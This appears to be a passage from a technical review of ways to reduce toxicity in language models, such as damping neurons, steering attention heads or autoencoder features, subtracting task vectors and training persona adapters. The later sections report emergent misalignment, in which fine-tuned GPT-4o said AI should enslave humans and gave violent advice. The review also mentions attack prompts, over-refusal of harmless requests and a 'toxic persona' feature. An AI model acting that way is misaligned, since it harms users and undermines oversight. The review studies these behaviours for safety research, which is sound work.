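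Another approach is to change the components that add hostility to the residual stream. These may be neurons, attention heads or the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. Changing a few components out of thousands should leave most of the model's computation intact. But this works only if a few components account for much of the toxic output and the experimenter can identify them.

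### Turning down toxic neurons

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) tested AurA, an early method of this kind, on models from 2023 and earlier. They gave each model 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments and recorded every neuron's highest value in each comment. They used these values to calculate each neuron's AUROC, the same probability that GAPS uses for entries of the residual stream. The AUROC is 0.5 for a neuron whose values don't help distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones, and 1 for a neuron whose values separate them perfectly.

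AurA then multiplies the neuron's value z by a factor a:

z′ = a · z

a = 1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5) if AUROC > 0.5, otherwise a = 1

For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 has its value multiplied by a factor of 0.4, so 5 becomes 2. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90 per cent of its value, and one that detects toxicity perfectly is set to zero. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a coefficient or decide how many neurons to change. Because the factors are fixed, a developer can also multiply them into the stored weights and run the model as usual.

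Switching the neurons off works badly if there are too many. In MPT-7B, setting every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero raised perplexity from 6 to over 1,000. The table compares AurA with a milder version of this approach, in which Suau and colleagues zeroed only the most toxic neurons and chose how many to zero based on what worked best for each model. Each cell gives a RoBERTa classifier's toxicity score on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia.

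| Model | Unaltered | Best number set to zero | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.348 / 28.90 | 0.289 / 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.346 / 8.99 | 0.180 / 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 7.39 | 0.389 / 7.38 | 0.243 / 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 | 0.290 / 6.04 | 0.187 / 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 5.72 | 0.341 / 5.78 | 0.240 / 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.131 / 7.92 | 0.218 / 7.96 |
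| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.103 / 6.78 | 0.173 / 6.96 |

AurA reduced toxicity in all seven models, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2. Human annotators also found the continuations about half as toxic on average. But zeroing worked better in Llama 2 and Mistral, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing lowered Llama 2's score on a set of common-sense tests by about 4 points, while AurA barely affected it. In Mistral, zeroing had almost no effect on the score. Those two models use a newer type of neuron that has since become standard, so AurA's lead in the other five may not hold in current models.

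AurA does not clearly outperform a careful search for the right number of neurons to scale down and the right scaling factor. In MPT-7B, halving the values of a well-chosen set of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, while AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. However, AurA avoids the need to repeat the search for every new model.

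Suau and colleagues combined AurA with prompts in Falcon-7B-instruct. Prompts asking for civil language reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AurA increased this to 2.35. Hostile prompts made the model 1.58 times as toxic as it was without a prompt, and AurA roughly halved the toxicity they produced. AurA failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. They think the Wikipedia comments used to find neurons may not have covered those ideas, so the search would have missed the relevant neurons. AurA therefore seems to weaken the kinds of toxic language found in its examples, which may not cover the whole trait.

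### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

AurA needs thousands of labelled comments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to do without them. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme but used open-weight models rather than Claude. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so it is already a kind of steering vector.

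Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a given purpose, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron and an analysis of the vector it adds. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

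This is almost the reverse of the *AxBench* result, in which the difference of means recognised concepts well but steered poorly. One possible reason is that the model itself adds a neuron's vector to the residual stream, whereas the difference between two averages may never occur in normal use. But harmful text is a broader category than toxic language, so the comparison does not show how much a few neurons could reduce insults or threats.

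Researchers had largely turned away from single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, adds the name "John" in text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

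In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. If the same is true of toxic neurons, damping them only when they are strongly active might keep most of the reduction in toxicity and do less damage than AurA, which scales them at every token. Some neurons still mix several functions, so a developer would have to check what else a neuron does before damping it.

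### Choosing attention heads by necessity and sufficiency

Inference-time intervention trains a probe on the output of each attention head and steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. But an accurate probe doesn't show that the head helps to produce toxic text. For example, a head that tracks mentions of a minority group could predict toxicity well because insults often target such groups, even if the head doesn't help to generate insults.

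Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, therefore rank heads by how necessary and sufficient they are for toxicity. Suppose an experimenter could run each of 100 prompts twice, once with a head's toxic signal present and once with it absent:

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Toxic only when the signal is present | 30 |
| Toxic either way | 20 |
| Not toxic either way | 50 |

The signal is necessary for a toxic output if removing it would make the output harmless. That is true of 30 of the 50 outputs that are toxic with the signal present, so the probability of necessity is 0.6. The signal is sufficient if adding it would make a harmless output toxic. That is true of 30 of the 80 outputs that are harmless without it, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.375. The probability that the signal is both necessary and sufficient is 30 out of 100, or 0.3. CausalDetox looks for the heads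 with the highest probability of being both.

In practice, Wang, Chen and colleagues don't run such pairs for every head. They estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability from recorded activations:

Score = (1 / 2σ²) · Σᵢ (uᵢ² + 2 · uᵢ · wᵢ)

Here uᵢ is how far the head's output on text i shifts a linear prediction of toxicity from its average, wᵢ is the shift due to context that all heads share, such as the topic, and σ² is the variance of the prediction error. Another small network estimates the shared context by summarising the heads' outputs in 32 numbers.

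The score is still based on correlations, with a correction for context. If the 32 numbers miss something important, a head that correlates with toxicity without causing it could still rank highly. Wang, Chen and colleagues say they don't claim to have fully identified causes inside the model, and they support their ranking with a separate test that switches off heads step by step.

Once they have chosen the heads, they steer each one by changing its output z:

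z′ = z + α · s · v

The vector v is the average difference between the head's outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, s is the spread of the head's outputs, and α is the strength of the intervention. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, generated the non-toxic versions of sentences from two collections of hateful text, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. People wrote the non-toxic versions in a third collection, ParaDetox.

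The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with 36 of its 1,024 heads steered at a strength of 5. Each cell gives the mean Detoxify score followed by perplexity.

| Test set | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Heads chosen by CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.250 / 13.01 | 0.208 / 19.42 | 0.183 / 13.02 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.299 / 16.38 | 0.236 / 17.45 | 0.214 / 16.98 |
| ParaDetox | 0.475 / 13.00 | 0.379 / 14.95 | 0.364 / 13.44 |

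CausalDetox also gave lower toxicity than selection by accuracy in Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B on all three sets. The consistency of this result is more convincing than the size of any single difference, since the largest was 5.3 points on a 100-point scale and some were smaller than the variation between runs. For Llama-3-8B, the clearest benefit was on ToxiGen, where CausalDetox lowered toxicity further without the large rise in perplexity.

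Wang, Chen and colleagues also had two people rate 60 sampled outputs from Llama-3-8B without telling them which method had produced each one. Rated toxicity fell from 0.240 for the unsteered model to 0.203 with heads chosen by accuracy and 0.184 with CausalDetox. Fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.89, 1.75 and 1.79 respectively. The ratings show an effect in the same direction as the classifier's scores, but 60 outputs are too few to show which way of choosing heads is better, since the difference between 0.203 and 0.184 amounts to about one output.

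### The cost of more heads and more force

Steering more heads, or steering them harder, can remove nearly all the measured toxicity. These are the ParaDetox results for Llama-3-8B, with fluency again rated from 0 to 2, this time by GPT-4o-mini:

| Heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.25 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.44 | 1.37 |
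| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.88 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |

The last row has the lowest toxicity by far, but only because the model has almost stopped writing usable text. With 72 heads, doubling the strength more than doubled perplexity. Acting on a small part of the model therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between toxicity and quality.

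The point at which text breaks down also differs between models, so a setting that works in one is a poor guide to another. In Mistral-7B, steering 5 heads at strength 5 gave a toxicity of 0.248 and a fluency of 1.70. With 18 heads at the same strength, toxicity fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose to 72 and fluency dropped to 0.30. Stronger steering had little effect on Qwen-7B, whose toxicity was 0.381 with 36 heads at strength 5 and 0.439 with 72 heads at strength 10.

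Wang, Chen and colleagues got a small improvement by adapting the steering direction to each input, basing it mainly on the 256 most similar training examples. In Llama-3-8B, this lowered ToxiGen toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8, and searching for similar examples slows the model down. They also fine-tuned the 36 chosen heads to concentrate information about toxicity in them. Steering the fine-tuned heads lowered toxicity to 0.169 without raising perplexity, although fluency fell slightly.

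### Heads that control style

*Steering at the Source* found a much smaller group of heads by locating where a trait direction first forms. It extracted directions for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, before and after each attention layer and each layer of neurons. The direction in the residual stream changed gradually in the early layers, shifted sharply after one attention layer, and then stayed almost the same until the end of the model. The sharp shift generally came at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering that attention layer's output strengthened the traits considerably, while steering the neuron layers' output had little effect.

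Within the attention layer, the paper gave each head a contribution score:

Contribution of head i = vᵢ · v

Here v is the trait direction in the output of the whole attention layer, and vᵢ is the part from head i. The parts add up to v, so a head scores highly if its part makes up a large share of v, and negatively if its part points against v. In each model, three heads stood out across the traits. The paper calls them style modulation heads.

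According to the paper, steering only these three heads controlled traits with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. This fits its explanation for the loss of coherence, since the three heads carry less unrelated information than the stream. However, the main claim is about strengthening traits, and none of the six traits was rudeness or hostility, so it doesn't establish how well steering the heads would reduce toxic output.

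The same heads also served very different traits, so they aren't specific to evil or humour. They seem to pass on whatever style the context calls for, and the direction added to them determines the style. Switching them off to prevent hostility could therefore also make a model less humorous or less able to adopt a requested tone.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Neurons and heads are parts of the model, but a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of parts. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature values fᵢ and then tries to rebuild h from them:

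fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

h ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c are learned. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so most feature values are zero for any token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. If a feature is active mainly in insults, its direction dᵢ is a candidate for steering, and the experimenter can subtract a fixed multiple of it from h. Subtracting fᵢ · dᵢ instead removes only as much of the feature as is present, so h stays unchanged when the feature is inactive.

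Choosing autoencoder features by their labels doesn't require pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers, but someone must first train the autoencoder, and the labels may be misleading. Features chosen this way scored lowest in the original *AxBench* comparison.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the method on social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and political views and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU scores changed little for any feature at strengths between −5 and 5. Scores dropped sharply beyond that range, and the model could become unusable at extreme settings.

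Within the safe range, turning up a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score on BBQ by about 3 per cent and the score for age bias by 17 per cent, without lowering accuracy. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias in all nine categories, but may have slightly lowered accuracy.

Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 per cent.

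Anthropic attributes these surprises partly to how the features were labelled. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, but the feature's effect on the output may not match that description. This matters for toxicity because a model needs to recognise abuse to respond to it well. A feature that is active in hate speech might help the model write hate speech, or help it notice and reject hate speech. In the second case, subtracting the feature could make the output worse.

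The experiment measured bias with multiple-choice questions rather than toxicity in free text, and it covered only 29 features out of millions. The researchers added each feature while the model was reading the question, so some effects could come from the model understanding the question differently. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts had about as much effect as features and were about as well targeted, so the method had no clear advantage over asking the model to be fair.

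### Predicting toxicity and causing it

All these methods find components that are active in toxic text, then change them in the hope that they also produce it. The simplest check is to change random components instead. When Suau and colleagues damped random neurons in MPT-7B, perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed. The neurons they had selected must therefore help to produce toxic text as a group, but many of them might only respond to it.

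Researchers can't easily tell from a feature's description whether changing it will affect the model's output. In an experiment published on Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, turning down only one of the features affected the model's response to a given prompt. One group, tested with the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that all seemed to be about blue. A developer who picks a toxicity feature by its description could easily choose one that has no effect on the model's response.

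Patching provides stronger evidence that a component causes a behaviour. The experimenter replaces the component's activations with ones recorded in a different run and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that patching about 5 per cent of neurons was enough to restore over 90 per cent of a model's safety performance on adversarial prompts. Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns. If neurons that cause toxic output are also important for helpfulness, scaling them down could make the model less helpful.

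Even a successful intervention may not reveal how the model normally produces a trait. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering against sycophancy lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and 2,998 connections between components were enough to carry almost the whole effect. They then compared the model's answers when it was told to be sycophantic with its answers when it was told not to be. Replacing only the part of the activations along the steering direction accounted for less than a third of that difference, so most of it must have come from other parts of the activations.

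Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu switched off 3,000 connections that helped to build the refusal direction, and the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests collapsed. Restoring only the value along that direction reversed 94 per cent of the drop. The model apparently relies heavily on this direction for refusal, but much less on the direction tested for sycophancy.

Toxicity could resemble either case. If it is like sycophancy, turning down a few components could make a model more polite in tests but leave it other ways to produce abuse. Monitoring those components to detect toxicity would also be risky, because they might stay inactive while the model produced toxic text in another way.

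## Removing a trait from the weights

Unlike most of the interventions described so far, a change to the stored weights is permanent. The edited model needs no special code and runs as fast as before, and anyone who downloads it gets the edit. But the edit applies to every prompt, including harmless ones, and it changes anything else that depends on the same weights.

### Subtracting a task vector

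One way to make a model less toxic starts by making a copy of it more toxic. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments and recorded how much each weight changed. They call this set of changes a task vector, τ, and they subtract it from the original model:

τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λ · τ

Here θ is all of a model's weights, and λ sets how much of the task vector to subtract. The experimenters choose λ using separate validation data.

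Suppose a model had only three weights, (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), and fine-tuning on toxic text changed them to (0.7, −0.2, 0.5). The task vector is the difference, (0.2, 0, −0.3). Subtracting it from the original weights with λ = 0.5 gives (0.4, −0.2, 0.95). The first and third weights move away from their toxic values, and the second stays the same because fine-tuning did not change it.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, using comments from the Civil Comments dataset with a toxicity score above 0.8. They used Detoxify to score 1,000 texts from each version of the model for toxicity, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

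| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0 | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector added | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 and raised perplexity by only 0.5. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, and training the model directly against toxic comments destroyed its ability to write. A random vector as large as the task vector had no effect, so the reduction in toxicity depends on the direction of the change. But GPT-2 Large is a small model from 2019, and later results on larger models are less favourable.

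### What subtraction assumes

Subtracting the whole task vector from the toxic copy would restore the original model exactly, whatever the vector's effect on toxicity. Subtracting it from the original produces weights that no training run has reached. The method assumes that if a change in one direction makes the model more toxic, the opposite change will make it less toxic. This is reasonable for very small changes, because a model's output varies smoothly with its weights, but it may fail for larger ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that combining weight changes can produce behaviour that simple linear models don't predict.

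Like a trait direction, a task vector captures anything else that sets the toxic examples apart, such as an informal style. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that subtracting ordinary task vectors from Llama-2-7B did not reduce toxicity effectively and harmed reasoning and general knowledge, because the vectors shared a component with those of unrelated models. The paper compared the toxic task vector with those of seven other models, fine-tuned on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and removed what they had in common. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

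An earlier method, Ext-Sub, also tries to subtract only the harmful part of a fine-tuned model. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it on SafeEdit, a benchmark they built from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. Attack prompts are texts designed to get a model to answer such questions. A classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe. SafeEdit therefore mostly measures compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language.

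Ext-Sub raised the average share of safe replies from 43.5 to 58.9 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 47.3 to 53.1 per cent in Mistral-7B. In two of the four groups of test queries, Mistral-7B gave fewer safe replies after the subtraction than before. A developer therefore can't assume that subtracting a bad behaviour will produce its opposite, even if the method worked on another model of the same size.

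### Training a trait into an adapter

Task vectors can also store personality traits. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tuned models for each of the Big Five traits, took the differences in weights and merged them into other models with a coefficient that set the strength of the trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026) stores each trait in a LoRA adapter, which is much smaller. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

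W′ = W + s · BA

The scale s works like a steering coefficient. When s is 1, the trait has its trained strength. At 0.5 roughly half the change applies, and at −1 the change is inverted. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain only about 524,000 at rank 64, the rank the paper used. A developer can keep the adapter separate or add BA to W permanently.

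The adapters come from character training, which teaches a model a consistent personality instead of a skill. The developer first writes a description of the character. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* reports that Anthropic has confirmed using supervised training to make its Claude models follow a document about who Claude should be. *Persona Cartography* used a much simpler description, or constitution, for a model that is high or low in one Big Five trait and does not vary in the other four.

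Training then had two stages. In the first, a larger "teacher" model wrote one answer that fitted the constitution and one that did not, and the adapter learned to favour the fitting answer through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model on text in which it reflected on its own character and talked to itself. They trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each trait, and a control adapter whose constitution required the model not to vary in any of the traits.

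The main change from earlier character training was that the teacher also wrote the rejected answers. If the untrained model writes them, the two answers can differ in style and quality as well as in the trait, and the adapter may learn those differences too. When the teacher wrote both answers, the adapters affected other traits less, and amplifiers and suppressors were more likely to move the trait in opposite directions.

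### Scaling, inverting and combining adapters

The experiments covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, although most of the detailed tests used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each trait generally rose or fell steadily as its adapter's scale changed, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up. In Llama, each adapter changed its own trait more than it changed the other traits, but none was completely independent.

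The clearest test of inversion used Gemma-3-27B-IT, which expresses increasing distress when it can't solve a problem. The researchers gave it impossible tasks over eight turns and had a judge model rate the frustration in its responses. Inverting the neuroticism amplifier lowered frustration about as much as the suppressor trained for that purpose, and inverting the suppressor raised it. Subtracting an adapter therefore seems to work for some traits in current models, at least when the adapter was trained on carefully matched answers.

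Lowering agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also made the model comply with more harmful requests. When agreeableness was raised, the model resisted more attempts to bypass its safety training but refused more harmless requests. Adding a conscientiousness amplifier to the agreeableness amplifier kept the resistance to attacks with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

These tests measured frustration, sycophancy and compliance, not toxicity. Gemma's frustrated answers contained pleas for help, for example, which are distressing to read but not abusive. The earlier prompting experiments give some reason to expect that an agreeableness amplifier, or an inverted suppressor, would reduce insults, but a developer would have to test this with a toxicity classifier.

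The control adapter shows that inversion can have side effects. It was meant to leave all five traits alone, yet it changed how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user disputed a correct answer, almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Part of what an adapter learns therefore comes from character training in general, and inverting the adapter inverts that part too. The researchers tried to correct for this by moving the adapters along a dimension that separated all ten from the original model, but the adapters then lost their traits. The shared part was apparently harder to remove than it had been for the toxic task vector in Llama-2-7B.

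Large changes also reduced ability. When the researchers combined five adapters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU scores mostly held steady up to a total scale of about 2 but were much more likely to fall beyond it. Larger models lost less. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning matched the intended personality most closely but lowered task performance, while prompting also matched it closely with little loss.

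### Projecting toxic directions out of the weights

A developer can also look for toxic directions in the model's activations and change the weights so that they no longer add anything to the activations in those directions. This avoids fine-tuning a toxic copy of the model. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) do this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. ProFS needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and a single pass through the model.

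For each pair i, let tᵢ be the activation for the toxic sentence minus the activation for the non-toxic one. The researchers first remove from every tᵢ its component along the average non-toxic activation, because that average mostly represents punctuation and common words like "the". They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep the top k directions v₁ to v_k. Finally, they remove these directions from the pattern w that each neuron adds to the residual stream:

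w′ = w − (w·v₁)v₁ − … − (w·v_k)v_k

ProFS scales each toxic direction to length 1 and removes it from the weights with the same projection used in steering. An edited neuron can then no longer write to the residual stream along a toxic direction, however active it becomes. Attention heads and earlier layers can still write along these directions because ProFS does not edit them.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They used the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Detoxify. They again measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

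| Training pairs | ProFS: toxicity (%) | Perplexity | DPO: toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 5 | 40.68 | 31.19 | 47.85 | 29.71 |
| 50 | 30.64 | 31.37 | 47.38 | 29.75 |
| 500 | 26.83 | 32.50 | 37.61 | 29.78 |
| 500, half with swapped labels | 28.15 | 31.96 | 51.40 | 29.95 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more with 50 preference pairs than DPO did with 500. Even with 2,000 pairs, DPO only reduced toxicity to 36.4 per cent. ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU, compared with 187 for DPO.

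The comparison is not quite fair, though, because ProFS with 500 pairs raised perplexity by 9 per cent, while DPO hardly changed it. Fereidouni and colleagues allowed a rise of only 5 per cent in their steering experiments. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 10 to 20 instead of 15 to 24, perplexity rose by only 2 per cent and toxicity was 32.0 per cent, still lower than with DPO.

ProFS is robust to swapped labels because swapping the labels of a pair turns tᵢ into −tᵢ, which lies on the same line, so the decomposition finds the same directions. A difference of means would lose its signal if half the labels were swapped, because the differences would tend to cancel out. ProFS is only robust to swaps within a pair. If many pairs differed mainly in topic, it could remove directions for that topic.

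The results depend heavily on the choice of directions and layers. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6 per cent.

ProFS was also tested on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and GPT-J. The paper reports that ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in almost every case and changed each model's average score on seven tests of ability by less than one point.

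It is less clear whether ProFS weakens a hostile trait or mainly the use of toxic words. In GPT-2, the two main toxic directions corresponded to swearwords and insults such as "stupid". Uppaal and colleagues offer sample answers from edited versions of Mistral-7B as evidence that the method works on concepts. One version could still explain the history of a swearword, so the edit had not erased the subject. Another, edited for general helpfulness and harmlessness, was asked how to steal passwords with a fake banking site. It replied that the user couldn't, then that they could try and would probably succeed but get caught. The paper seems too lenient in counting this as a refusal.

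### Editing one layer from one example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), needs only one example, which consists of a harmful query, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. It runs the model on both replies and picks the layer where their activations are furthest apart, which the paper calls the toxic layer. It then fine-tunes only the weights with which that layer's neurons write to the residual stream, for a few steps, to reduce

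Loss = −c · ln p(safe reply | query) + D

The first term falls as the safe reply becomes more likely. D measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on an ordinary question have moved from their original values, so it discourages unrelated changes. The constant c balances the two terms. Unlike ProFS, DINM has no protection against a wrong label, so swapping the two replies would train the model to give the unsafe one.

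Choosing the right layer rather than a random one raised the average share of safe replies from 67.9 to 96.6 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 80.3 to 88.6 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

In addition to the edit, DINM relies on an instruction added to the end of every query, which tells the model to answer if the request is reasonable. The table shows the percentage of safe replies when both the harmful question and the attack prompt differed from those in the example.

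| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 48.7 |
| Instruction only | 55.3 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 52.2 | 60.6 |
| Both | 77.5 | 93.6 |

In both models, the instruction alone did better than the edit alone. The best results therefore need the instruction as well as the edit, and a user who runs the edited weights without the instruction loses much of the benefit.

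Wang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that DINM partly erases the toxic region, whereas DPO leaves it in place and steers activations away from it. Using a probe, they found that the DINM edit reduced the toxicity of the region's weights by 2.72 per cent, which is a small change to describe as erasure. The edit did not change the activations flowing into the region, because DINM edits nothing before that point.

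In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B gave safe replies 97.1 per cent of the time with DINM and 93.7 per cent with DPO. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 92.2 and 84.2 per cent. DPO also did far more damage to Mistral-7B, cutting its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 51.2 to 6.1 per cent, while DINM cut it to 42.9. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell from 55.2 per cent to 50.1 with DPO and 51.6 with DINM.

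A lower score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean the edit erased knowledge. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. They had learned to repeat the safe reply from the training example, even to harmless questions. DINM also made models repeat sentences, and Mistral-7B became worse at summarising articles. Its score for overlap with human-written summaries fell from 16.4 to 13.0.

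## Keeping a harmful trait from being learned in fine-tuning

Editing the weights can weaken a trait that a model already has, but later fine-tuning may teach it a new one. For example, a company might fine-tune a chatbot on old support conversations to teach it about the company's products. If some of the staff were rude, the chatbot may also learn to be rude. Deleting the rude conversations would remove the product knowledge in them, so researchers have looked for ways to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the harmful trait.

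### How narrow training produces broad hostility

A model can learn a harmful trait from training data that contains no hostile language. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw, without any comment or explanation. The model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But when asked ordinary questions, it also sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave violent advice or praised Nazi ideology. On eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, a judge model rated 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

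Some misaligned answers are openly hostile, but others are polite advice that could injure someone, so a drop in misalignment is only indirect evidence of a drop in toxicity.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the examples imply, since the assistant seems malicious only when it gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

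Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a solution. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, misalignment began to grow after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at the coding task.

### The toxic persona feature

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its pretraining text. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code, so strengthening that character helps the model predict the training examples. But the same character also threatens people and gives dangerous advice.

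Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

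They named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active in toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and it is also active when users try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

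These results are much better evidence than the feature's activity alone that the toxic persona plays a causal role, but it explains only some of the bad behaviour. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different training sets activated different combinations of features. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona also led it to recommend more illegal actions without making more factual errors.

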